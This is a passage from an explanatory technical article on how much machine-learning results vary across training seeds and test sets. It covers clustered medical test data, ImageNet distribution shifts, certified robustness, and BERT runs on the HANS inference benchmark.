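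With two classes, this property determines the noise. Consider the examples that a share q of runs label positive. By calibration, a share q of these examples are positive, and each of them has an error rate of 1 − q. The remaining share, 1 − q, are negative and have an error rate of q. The average error rate in the group is therefore 2q(1 − q). The variance of the error on each example is q(1 − q), whatever its true label, which is exactly half the error rate. Averaging over all groups and ignoring the small distribution-wise variance gives

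Var(err_S) ≈ err/(2n),

where err is the pipeline's average error rate. With 5% error and 10,000 test examples, the standard deviation is 0.16 percentage points. To get lower noise, one would need a more accurate pipeline or a larger test set.

Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks, one for each way of dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups. The formula predicted the spread with an R² of 0.996. The usual binomial formula, err(1 − err)/n, had a mean squared error 70 times as large. It treats every example as equally hard, although most are ones that nearly every run gets right. For k classes, Jordan proves only a lower bound on the variance, err/(nk), whose square root is half the observed standard deviation for the long CIFAR-10 runs.

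The two runs label 240 and 231 of 300 hospital images correctly, an average error of 21.5%. If the task has two classes and the pipeline is calibrated on these images, the formula gives a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points for each score and 2.7 for the gap between them. The observed gap of three points is therefore unremarkable.

However, calibration is least dependable on shifted data. Kirsch and Gal (2022) found in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that it deteriorates as runs disagree more, even on in-distribution data, and that it also changes under distribution shift. Checking calibration on a new population requires labels from that population. Calibration can also fail without a shift. In a calibrated pipeline, the error rate equals the rate at which two runs disagree. In the 2021 paper, networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-100 images from different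 initial weights had an error rate of 68% but disagreed on only 59% of the test images.

In two-class tasks, two runs disagree on an example with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice the variance of the error on that example, whether or not the pipeline is calibrated. Replacing err with the disagreement rate therefore gives the right noise term on any test set and requires no labels.

Counting disagreements also gives a direct test for two particular runs. Suppose the two hospital runs differ in accuracy by three percentage points, or nine of the 300 images. If they disagree on 65 images, the first is right on 37 and the second on 28. A fair coin tossed 65 times gives a split at least this uneven about a third of the time, so the gap is weak evidence of a real difference. If they disagree on only nine images, the first is right on all nine. Nine tosses of a fair coin all land the same way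 only 0.4% of the time, so the same gap is much stronger evidence.

### Clustered test data

All these calculations require test examples drawn independently. Medical images often don't meet this condition, because researchers cut thousands of small patches from a single tissue slide, and patches from one slide share the same patient, stain and scanner. A run that does well on one patch will probably do well on many others from the same slide.

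Survey statisticians express the loss of information as a design effect. For clusters of m examples each, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives it as

DE = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, the share of total variance that lies between clusters. Dividing the number of examples by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent examples that would give an equally precise average. It equals the number of examples when ρ is zero and the number of clusters when ρ is one. With ten slides, 1,000 patches per slide and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 100.9, so the 10,000 patches are equivalent to about 99 independent ones for estimating the average. Cutting more patches from the same slides barely helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of slides divided by ρ, which is 100 here.

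Even a small correlation matters when clusters are large. Littenberg and MacLean (2006) measured ρ for 112 characteristics of patients in 73 medical practices in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*. The median was 0.0185. With 1,000 patches per slide, that value would give 10,000 patches an effective sample size of about 500. The highest was 0.288, so ρ for one quantity is a poor estimate of ρ for another.

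The effect is also large in tests of language models, where several questions often concern the same passage. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated that the standard error of a model's score on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, was 1.34 points when adjusted for this grouping and 0.44 points when not.

The relevant ρ for comparing two runs is that of their example-by-example differences. A slide that is hard for every run makes each run's errors cluster, but this shared difficulty cancels out when one run's score is subtracted from the other's. In *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology*, Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026) tested software that finds blurred, folded or inked areas on 24 slides. Four slides held 70% of the annotated pixels, and the effective number of slides, by a related formula for unequal weights, was 6.2. The 95% interval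 for one model's F1 score, a measure of detection accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was nearly 0.4 wide. Even so, by comparing models on the same slides, they were able to detect an improvement as small as 0.016 from one change to the training objective.

### Real on ten slides, unknown at the next hospital

Clustering also distorts Jordan's estimator. Suppose every run has the same average accuracy over all possible slides, but its accuracy on each slide varies around the runs' average for that slide with a standard deviation of 5 points, independently across slides. On ten slides with 1,000 patches each, the runs' overall scores will have a standard deviation of 5/√10, or about 1.6 points.

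These differences are real in the sense that another 10,000 patches from the same ten slides would put the runs in nearly the same order. But on ten new slides, each run would deviate by a new amount on each slide, and the order would be unrelated to the old one.

Applying Jordan's estimator to patches would count almost all of the 1.6 points as variation in true accuracy. About a tenth of all pairs of patches come from the same slide, and their strong covariance raises the average. A split-half check would mislead in the same way if patches from the same slide fell in both halves.

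The remedy is to treat each slide as one example. Jordan's proof does not require an error to be 0 or 1, so eᵢ can be a run's error rate on slide i, with n equal to ten. The corrected estimate would then be zero on average in this case. For the split-half check, no slide should appear in both halves.

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of game-playing agents trained with different seeds and tested on many maps, separates the sources of variance in a way that fits slides too. With J slides and m patches per slide, the variance between runs' scores is

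V = σ²_run + σ²_run×slide / J + σ²_patch / (J · m).

The first term comes from differences between runs that hold on every slide, the second from runs doing better on some slides than on others, and the third from individual patches. Adding patches per slide reduces only the third term, while adding slides reduces both the second and third. A run's advantage carries over to new slides only to the extent that it comes from the first term.

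Hospitals add another level of clustering, because all the slides from one hospital may share a scanner and a staining method. If a run leads on many slides from one hospital, that is good evidence that it will lead on further slides from the same hospital. But it doesn't show how much the lead varies between hospitals, because estimating that takes at least two of them. Camelyon17, a tumour-detection benchmark, has this limitation because it has only one test hospital.

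### Evaluation intervals and training variance

Published error bars for a model's accuracy can come from different procedures. A common one is the bootstrap, which samples with replacement from the original test set to make a new one of the same size, then recomputes the score, usually repeating this thousands of times. Resampling individual examples gives a different interval from resampling whole clusters, and neither interval includes variation from training.

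| Procedure | What stays fixed | What the spread measures |
|---|---|---|
| Resample examples | The trained models and the clusters | How much scores would change with other examples from the same clusters |
| Resample clusters | The trained models | How much scores would change with other clusters from the same source |
| Retrain with new seeds | The test set | How much scores would change if someone ran the pipeline again |

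Scores can vary much more when a model is retrained than when the test questions are resampled. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and tested them on 1,000 questions. The choice of questions gave a margin of ±3.4 points, or a standard deviation of about 1.7. Three runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4. This second figure is rough because it comes from only three runs, and one poor run accounts for nearly all of the spread. On the logic questions, that run scored 35.6 while the others scored about 55. This drop suggests that many errors occurred together, as the covariance term would predict. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had spent weeks building better training data in response to differences smaller than the spread between these runs.

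Retraining alone is not enough either, because testing every run on the same examples does not show how much the scores depend on the choice of examples. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and never change their answers. Repeating the test would give the same scores, but 100 other questions could easily reverse the order, because each score has a standard deviation of about 5 questions. *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology* (2026) does not count its nine combinations of seeds as nine independent biological observations, because more seeds do not add more slides.

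The right procedure depends on the decision. A hospital choosing between two finished models should keep the models fixed and resample the test slides, or hospitals if it has data from several. Someone comparing two training pipelines also needs several runs of each, because a single run might produce an unusually good or bad model. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) describes a bootstrap for such comparisons that resamples both seeds and test examples.

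Resampling clusters is unreliable when there are only a few. *GYROval* (2026), drawing on earlier work in econometrics, puts the usual minimum at about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20, tests that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8 to 12% of the time. Resampling ten slides is therefore likely to give an interval that is too narrow, even when done correctly.

Anyone who combines the two kinds of uncertainty also has to avoid counting the same noise twice. For one run and one test set of n independent examples, both drawn at random, the total variance of the score is

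E[err(h)(1 − err(h))]/n + Var(err(h)).

The first term is the binomial variance, which can be estimated by resampling test examples, and the second is the distribution-wise variance. Using the raw variance of test scores across runs as the second term would count the noise from borderline examples twice, because the binomial term already includes it. For the long CIFAR-10 runs, the correct total standard deviation is 0.23 points, while adding the raw variance instead gives 0.27. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) suggests resampling the test set separately for each seed and pooling the results, which also counts this noise twice and makes the interval somewhat too wide for a single run. The error is conservative and becomes negligible when most of the spread between runs is real.

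## Thousands of repeated runs in image classification

Training a small image classifier takes so little compute that it can be repeated thousands of times. With that many runs, Jordan's estimator can detect real differences of a few hundredths of a percentage point.

### CIFAR-10

Jordan trained a nine-layer ResNet, a common type of image classifier, 60,000 times at each of three training lengths, and also tested 60,000 untrained networks with random initial weights. The spread in test accuracy narrowed sharply with training.

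| Passes through the data | Standard deviation, in points | Gap between best and worst run, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

After 64 passes, the runs averaged 94.42% accuracy. A few exceeded 95%, making over a tenth fewer errors than average, mostly through luck.

The 0.033-point standard deviation of true accuracy after 64 passes depends partly on the learning rate. Jordan trained 1,000 networks at each of 13 learning rates, and a rate of 0.5 gave both the highest average accuracy and the smallest spread. Doubling that rate raised the observed standard deviation only from 0.148 to 0.168 points but increased the estimated distribution-wise variance fivefold. Jordan conjectures that the best learning rate is generally the largest one at which runs do not differ much in true accuracy. If so, the standard deviation of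 true accuracy could be much larger than 0.033 points in a poorly tuned pipeline.

### ImageNet and four related test sets

Jordan also trained 1,000 networks of a larger type, ResNet-18, on ImageNet. They averaged 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet's validation images. Jordan tested all of them on four other image sets with the same kinds of objects. The last column of the table is calculated from the estimates, assuming that true accuracy is normally distributed.

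| Test set | Contents | Standard deviation of true accuracy, in points | Expected gap between best and worst of 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | Photographs like the training images | 0.034 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet-V2 | A rebuilt test set | 0.071 | 0.32 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in unusual positions and settings | 0.179 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures, cartoons and other renditions | 0.181 | 0.81 |
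| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 0.257 | 1.16 |

The two smallest figures are imprecise. The observed standard deviation on the validation images was 0.118 points, and a variance estimated from 1,000 runs has a standard error of about 4.5%, so the true value could be between zero and about 0.05 points. ImageNet-V2 has a fifth as many images and more noise, so its true value could be between zero and slightly above 0.1 points. The three larger figures are clearly above these limits.

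The spread under shift is therefore real, and it is more than seven times as large on sketches as on the validation images. It is still small in absolute terms, since two randomly chosen runs would differ on sketches by 0.29 points on average.

Across runs, scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch had a correlation of about 0.37 (R² = 0.14). Test-set noise weakens such correlations, so the true one is probably higher. For ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, R² was 0.001. Scores on both of these sets have substantial real variation between runs, so noise is unlikely to be obscuring a strong correlation.

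### Artificially corrupted photographs

Some shifts produce much larger differences between runs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model that Google had pretrained on about 300 million images. The BiT runs differed in both the seed and the type of distribution used to initialize the output layer's weights, so their spread may slightly overstate the effect of the seed alone.

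D'Amour and colleagues tested these models on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-C, which applies artificial corruptions to the ImageNet validation photographs. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent and the standard deviation across runs in percentage points. The corruptions are at their strongest setting.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
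| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |

These raw test-set figures include noise, but it accounts for very little of the larger ones. Each corruption test uses 50,000 images, and the variance of the error on a single image can't exceed one quarter. Independent errors would therefore give a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/50,000), or 0.22 points. Almost all of the 2.4 points under pixelation must come from real differences between runs.

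Scores on different stress tests were only weakly correlated. A run that coped well with one corruption was not reliably better on another.

Accuracy on ObjectNet varied little between runs, even though the runs often gave different answers. Two ResNet-50 runs disagreed on about 16% of the ImageNet validation images but on about half of the ObjectNet images. Most of these disagreements cancelled out in the overall accuracy.

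A newer experiment found a similar spread on corrupted images. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) trained a ResNet-18 eight times with a method for improving robustness to corruption. Accuracy ranged from 68.2% to 68.5% on ImageNet and from 34.2% to 37.6% on ImageNet-C. The runs with the lowest and highest accuracy on ImageNet-C both scored 68.5% on ImageNet.

The paper describes the variance across seeds as minimal. Every seed beat the ordinary model's 32.9% on ImageNet-C, but the best and worst seeds differed by 3.4 points, which is more than the method's average gain of 2.5 points.

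The same eight runs' scores on corrupted ImageNet-V2 photographs had a correlation of 0.99 with their ImageNet-C scores. One unusually good run accounts for much of this correlation, but both sets also had the same worst run. The advantage therefore carried over to new photographs with similar corruptions, which would not happen if it came from luck on particular images.

### Test size, training data and shortcuts

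Large test sets reduce only test-set noise, which Jordan's estimates already exclude, so the many separately collected images in ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch probably don't explain the modest spread on those sets. The spread on pixelated images is large even with 50,000 test images.

Diverse training data could also make runs more alike. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets found in infants* (2025) did 80 training runs of a ResNet-50 on a very small set of object images. Accuracy averaged 58%, with a standard deviation of about 3 points, compared with 0.1 points for the ResNet-50 runs on ImageNet. Some of that difference may be test-set noise, and the tasks also differ in other ways.

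On CIFAR-10, Jordan compared removing 80% of the training images with removing data augmentation. Both reduced average accuracy to about 87.5%, but the runs without augmentation had 3.5 times as much variance. Varied views of each image therefore seem to stabilise training. However, combining the predictions of many runs raised accuracy to 91.2% without augmentation and to only 89.8% with fewer images. This means the runs without augmentation made more varied errors, so part of their extra variance is probably test-set noise.

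Broad pretraining does not reliably reduce the spread. BiT had a smaller standard deviation than ResNet-50 under pixelation but a larger one on ObjectNet and under changed contrast. The difference under changed contrast arises partly because ResNet-50 scored so low there that its runs had little room to differ. On the probit scale, which adjusts for this, both models have a standard deviation of about 0.05 under changed contrast. BiT's is about a quarter of ResNet-50's under pixelation and about twice as large on ObjectNet.

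Current medical models also differ widely in how much their results depend on the seed. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) fine-tuned four pretrained models on chest X-rays, with three repeat seeds each, and tested them all on the same 3,000 images. It measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The standard deviation was at most 0.001 for two of the models, 0.006 for a third and 0.014 for the fourth, CheXWorld. CheXWorld's original run scored 0.616, while its three repeats averaged 0.579. *On the Stability and Robustness of Vision Transformers for Neurodegenerative Disease Classification* (Navet et al., 2026) found that several reported gains on brain scans disappear once researchers report the variation between runs.

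The third candidate, the absence of a single decisive shortcut, best fits the pattern of large and small spreads. Suppose one cue decides the answer on 10% of the test images, and half the runs have learned to use it. Each run then gets those images either all right or all wrong, which gives accuracy a standard deviation of 5 points across runs. If 100 independent cues each decide 0.1% of the images instead, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 points. A single cue would produce the 0.257-point spread that Jordan found on sketches if it decided only about 0.5% of the images.

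ObjectNet varies the position and surroundings of its objects in many ways, so a run may do better on some images and worse on others. Pixelation changes every image in the same way, so a run that is sensitive to it is affected on many images at once. But brightness changes also apply to every image, and the spread between runs there was small. A change to every image can produce a large spread only if the runs also differ in how well they cope with it.

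Bird photographs with artificial backgrounds offer a more direct test. In the Waterbirds-95% benchmark, the water or land background matches the type of bird in 95% of training images. In Waterbirds-100% it always matches, so a model could classify every training image by the background alone. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of bird and background. With standard training, it was 64.9 ± 1.5% on Waterbirds-95% and 46.4 ± 6.9% on Waterbirds-100%. If the ± figures are standard deviations across runs, the 5% of training images with mismatched backgrounds greatly reduced the variation between runs. Sampling noise alone could produce a standard deviation of 6.9 points only if the worst-scoring group had about 50 images or fewer.

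### Images outside the range of the training data

In the main text, Jordan calls the cause of the extra variance under shift unknown, but argues in an appendix that the results support a theory from *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024). The theory distinguishes two kinds of shift. In an in-support shift, every new input could reasonably have come from the training distribution, though some inputs become more or less common. An out-of-support shift adds something that the training data lack, such as night-time images for a model trained only on daytime ones.

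Their theorem concerns logistic regression, a linear classifier with weight vector w. Suppose that all training inputs lie in a subspace W of the full input space, and that the training loss has a minimum. The gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of training inputs, so each step of gradient descent changes only the part of w inside W. With a suitable learning rate, training ends at

ŵ = w* + P w₀,

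where w* lies in W and depends only on the training data, w₀ is the initial weight vector, and P keeps only the part of it perpendicular to W. Two runs that start from w₀ and w₀′ therefore give scores for an input x that differ by

(P w₀ − P w₀′) · x.

This difference is zero for every input inside W but depends on the initial weights for inputs outside W. So the theory predicts that in-support shifts affect all runs alike, while out-of-support shifts can affect them differently.

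Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested a related prediction, that pretraining should help only with out-of-support shifts. They compared 55 pretrained models with the trend among 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet. No pretrained model beat that trend by more than 1.8 points on ImageNet-V2, but some beat it substantially on ImageNet-Sketch. These results are about the benefits of pretraining, so they are only indirect evidence about different seeds.

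Jordan supports the theory by showing that the distribution-wise variance was 13 times as large on ImageNet-Sketch as on ImageNet-V2. But ImageNet-V2 is meant to reproduce the original distribution, so the comparison also fits the simpler idea that any large shift increases the variance. Waterbirds is a better test, because the 95% version includes every combination of bird and background in training while the 100% version leaves out two. The spread was larger in the 100% version, which fits the theory.

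The theory attributes all differences between runs to the initial weights, but changing only the data order produced just as much spread in Jordan's long CIFAR-10 runs. The BiT runs also differed markedly under changed contrast, though all their weights outside the output layer started from the same pretrained values. In a deep network, unlike in logistic regression, training can reach different minima from almost the same starting point. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that even tiny changes early in training reliably sent otherwise identical runs to different minima. The same changes had much less effect later in training.

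Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, reached a similar distinction without relying on differences in initial weights. They split a model's expected squared error into a bias, which is the error of the average prediction, and a variance between runs. A change in how labels depend on inputs increases the bias, which harms the runs in common. New kinds of input increase the variance. For a very wide network whose training examples have little similarity to one another, they derive

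average variance = (n/2λ) · MMD² + C.

Here n is the number of training examples, λ measures an example's similarity to itself, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) is the distance between the training inputs and the shifted inputs. C depends on the shifted inputs, the network, n and λ, but not on MMD. If the shifted test set, n and λ are fixed, runs therefore vary more when the training inputs are farther from the shifted ones.

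This variance concerns the prediction for each input, while Jordan's distribution-wise variance also requires errors on different inputs to occur together. The first can be large while the second is small, as on ObjectNet, where runs disagree on about half the images but their accuracy has a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Distance from the training data can explain why two runs disagree, but a large gap in accuracy also requires one run to be right more often than the other on the inputs where they disagree.

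### Certified robustness

Runs with equal accuracy can also differ in certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a program can prove that no small change would alter the model's answer. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ten on images of the Martian surface, some showing frost. They gave a verification program up to five minutes to check each of 100 test images per network.

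The MNIST networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. When the permitted change to each pixel was 0.007, the program certified 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The largest gap between two networks was 83 points. For comparison, Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers on methods for improving certified robustness. The largest gain in any of them was 9.85 points, and none gave confidence intervals.

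Two features of the experiment magnify the contrast with accuracy. Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% test accuracy, which kept the accuracies close together. The certified share also falls steeply as the permitted change grows, from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. At that rate, the networks' tolerance for changes needs to vary by only about a seventh to produce a spread of 28.9 points. An image without a certificate is not necessarily vulnerable, because the program may have run out of time.

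With 100 images, noise can produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points, so the differences on MNIST are real. When Le and Cao split the images into two halves, the correlation between a network's two scores was at least 0.966. On the Mars images, the standard deviation was 0.198 points for accuracy and 4.9 to 11.8 points for certified robustness, depending on the permitted change. At five of the six settings, the standard deviation for certified robustness was no more than 6.3 points, so noise could account for most of the spread, and the lowest correlation between halves was 0.311. Picking the network with the most certificates would therefore probably work on new MNIST digits but be much less reliable on new Mars images.

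## Repeated fine-tuning tested on HANS

Training runs of the same language model have differed in accuracy by more than 60 percentage points on particular types of example in HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a collection of sentence pairs. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen designed HANS to detect models that use shortcuts to classify sentences (*Right for the Wrong Reasons*, 2019). By comparison, runs of the same image classifier seldom differ by more than about ten points, even on badly distorted photographs.

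### The task and three shortcuts

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. The correct label is "entailment" if it does, "contradiction" if the premise rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" otherwise. "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". "I live in Carrollton" neither implies nor rules out "I have a house in Carrollton", so that pair is neutral.

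The usual training data come from MNLI, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. It contains 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. Crowd workers wrote a hypothesis for each premise they were given (*The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, 2017). The training set has about 393,000 pairs, from only five of the genres. The "matched" development set has 9,815 further pairs from those five genres, so accuracy on it is in-distribution accuracy.

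HANS tests whether a model relies on any of three rules that often give the right answer on MNLI but are not valid. In each example below, the rule wrongly predicts entailment.

| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: a premise implies any hypothesis built from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence: a premise implies any unbroken string of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
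| Constituent: a premise implies any complete grammatical unit within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

Training on MNLI does little to discourage these rules. In the training set, 2,158 pairs support the lexical overlap rule and only 261 contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them by learning a separate rule about negation. Always following the lexical overlap rule would make a model wrong on at most 261 of 392,702 training pairs, lowering its accuracy by less than 0.07 percentage points. At the same rate, it would be wrong on about seven development pairs. In-distribution accuracy therefore barely distinguishes a model that uses the rule from one that doesn't, which is when seeds can matter most.

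McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen generated HANS from 30 templates, ten for each rule. Each rule gives the right answer in five of its templates and the wrong answer in the other five. They filled each template with different nouns and verbs to make 1,000 pairs, choosing words so that every sentence was plausible and a model could not guess the answer from the content. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and the second covers both "neutral" and "contradiction", so guessing scores 50%. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample. Crowd workers averaged 76%, with almost the same accuracy on entailment and non-entailment, which suggests that their mistakes did not come from the three rules.

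BERT has difficulty with HANS, but its architecture allows it to do well on both HANS and MNLI. When the researchers added 30,000 pairs built on the HANS templates to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS and scored 84.4% on MNLI, compared with 84.1% before. Some of the improvement on HANS may have come from learning the templates, because BERT did not always do well on templates that the researchers had left out of the extra training data.

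### One hundred runs of BERT

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, using a different seed each time and making three passes through the data. Accuracy on the development set ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and on average two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and all were wrong on 526, so their scores differed only because of the remaining 28%.

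These are the HANS results for the six combinations of rule and correct answer. All figures are percentages, except the standard deviations, which are in percentage points.

| Rule | Correct answer | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Entailment | 93 | 98 | 96 | 1 |
| Subsequence | Entailment | 98 | 100 | 99 | under 1 |
| Constituent | Entailment | 96 | 100 | 99 | 1 |
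| Lexical overlap | Non-entailment | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| Subsequence | Non-entailment | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Constituent | Non-entailment | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

Five of the six categories are fairly stable, mostly because nearly every run answers "entailment" nearly every time. This gives high scores where entailment is correct and low ones where it is not. The exception is the set of pairs on which the lexical overlap rule fails. These come from five templates:

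| Template | Example (the first sentence does not imply the second) | Range | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The doctor visited the lawyer. The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0–66 | 19 | 17 |
| Preposition | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. The artists saw the manager. | 4–76 | 41 | 18 |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. The author saw the judge. | 9–67 | 33 | 14 |
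| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. The athlete saw the judge. | 12–72 | 45 | 15 |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. The student stopped the doctor. | 0–4 | 1 | 1 |

Accuracy on a single template can vary widely between runs even when the average for its category does not. Among the constituent pairs, accuracy on clauses that follow a word such as "unless" ranged from 14% to 70%. The category average varied less because no run scored above 3% on some of the other templates, such as sentences joined by "or".

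These results also change how to read the original HANS experiment, which tested a single BERT run. That run scored 0% on subject-object swaps, although other research had found that BERT could tell subjects from objects. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen took this to mean that training on MNLI had not taught BERT to use this knowledge for inference. With another seed, they might have seen 66% and drawn a more favourable conclusion.

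McCoy and colleagues cite earlier experiments with similar results on artificial tasks. In one, 50 runs all scored above 99% in-distribution but anywhere from near 0% to over 90% on a shifted test. Researchers had designed some of those training sets to leave out certain types of example, so that more than one rule fit the data, but MNLI was not designed that way.

### Why test-set noise cannot explain the spread

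Each template has 1,000 pairs. If a run's errors on different pairs were independent, only the single-example terms in the variance decomposition would remain, and each of those is at most 0.25. The standard deviation of the scores could then be at most √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. For a category of 5,000 pairs, the limit would be 0.7 points.

The observed standard deviations are 17 points for subject-object swaps and 12 points for the HANS category that includes them. If the standard deviation were 1.6 points, the best and worst of 100 runs would typically differ by about 8 points, but on the swaps they differed by 66.

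Independent errors therefore account for less than 1% of the variance on swaps, and error covariance accounts for the rest. The average covariance between two swap pairs is about 0.17², or 0.03, whereas for Jordan's long CIFAR-10 runs it was about one ten-millionth. Covariance this large makes scores on 1,000 swap pairs vary as much as if the test had only about five unrelated questions of the same average difficulty.

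The calculation treats the 1,000 pairs as a sample of everything the template could generate. Within that population, the differences between runs are real, and another 1,000 pairs from the template would rank the runs in nearly the same order. The calculation does not test whether the ranking would hold for sentences that people actually write.

### Ten seeds on fifteen test sets

Zhou and colleagues looked for the same instability elsewhere. They trained eight models ten times each on MNLI combined with SNLI, an older collection of pairs based on image captions. They then tested every run on three standard sets and twelve analysis sets, which researchers build to examine particular weaknesses. To compare sets of different sizes, they normalised each standard deviation (SD):

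normalised deviation = (SD on the set / SD on MNLI) · √(size of the set / size of MNLI).

The square root adjusts for set size, because a larger set would have a smaller standard deviation if errors were independent. The highest value was 27.4, on a test of numerical reasoning, for the large version of RoBERTa, a model like BERT but pretrained on ten times as much data. Its accuracy on that test had a standard deviation of 5.25 points, compared with 0.17 on MNLI. The highest value on HANS was 18.5, for the large version of BERT. Its standard deviation there was only 1.78 points, about ten times that on MNLI, and the adjustment for HANS's larger size raises the ratio to 18.5.

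The standard deviation of 1.78 points is much smaller than the 66-point range because Zhou and colleagues report accuracy over all of HANS, and the unstable category makes up only a sixth of it. If accuracy varied only in that category, with a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard deviation over all of HANS would be just 2 points.

ESIM, a pre-BERT network, had a normalised deviation of only 0.8 on HANS. Its average accuracy was 49.9%, which is what a model would score by nearly always answering "entailment". Its runs were similar because they all failed in the same way, so a small spread between runs doesn't by itself show that a model is good.

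The next table splits the variance for the smaller BERT. As in the paper, the entries are square roots of variances, in percentage points, so the values in the last two columns must be squared before they are added.

| Test set | Pairs | Observed SD | Single-example part | Covariance part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 9,815 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 9,832 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
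| SNLI | 9,842 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| BREAK-NLI (replaced words) | 8,193 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| HANS | 30,000 | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| SNLI-hard | 3,261 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Stress test: length | 9,815 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Stress test: spelling | 8,243 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Stress test: negation | 9,815 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Stress test: word overlap | 9,815 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.88 |
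| Stress test: antonyms | 1,561 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Stress test: numbers | 7,596 | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |
| SICK (image and video descriptions) | 9,841 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| EQUATE, quantities in real text | 1,384 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| EQUATE, quantities in controlled tests | 8,318 | 3.47 | 0.31 | 3.45 |

On SNLI the covariance is negative, so the table gives the square root of its absolute value. A variance estimated from ten runs has a relative standard error of about 47%, so small differences between rows mean little, but the difference between the extremes is far too large to be due to chance. Single examples account for over half the variance on matched MNLI and for less than half a percent on HANS.

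Some of the spread may depend on exactly when training stops. Zhou and colleagues saved each model every 500 steps and found that accuracy on the numerical test could change dramatically from one saved copy to the next within a single run, while accuracy on MNLI followed a smooth curve.

### Repeated questions or a consistent rule

Zhou and colleagues attribute the high covariance in HANS, the numerical test and the controlled half of EQUATE to the rules or templates used to generate their examples. Sets closer to natural text, such as SNLI-hard and the other half of EQUATE, have much lower covariance. When they arranged HANS by template and plotted the correlations between examples, the strong correlations formed blocks that matched the templates.

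They also show the two HANS examples with the highest covariance, 0.278, but this pair is weaker evidence. A covariance of 0.278 is the largest that ten runs can produce, and it occurs when five runs get both examples right and the other five get both wrong. HANS contains about 450 million pairs of examples, so some would reach this value by chance.

The spread can be read as largely a product of the test. HANS contains 30 kinds of sentence pair with 1,000 examples of each, so a run that misjudges one kind gets 1,000 examples wrong. These kinds of pair are rare in ordinary text. If pairs that contradict the lexical overlap rule were as common as they are in MNLI's training data, a run that did 50 points better on them would gain only about 0.03 points overall.

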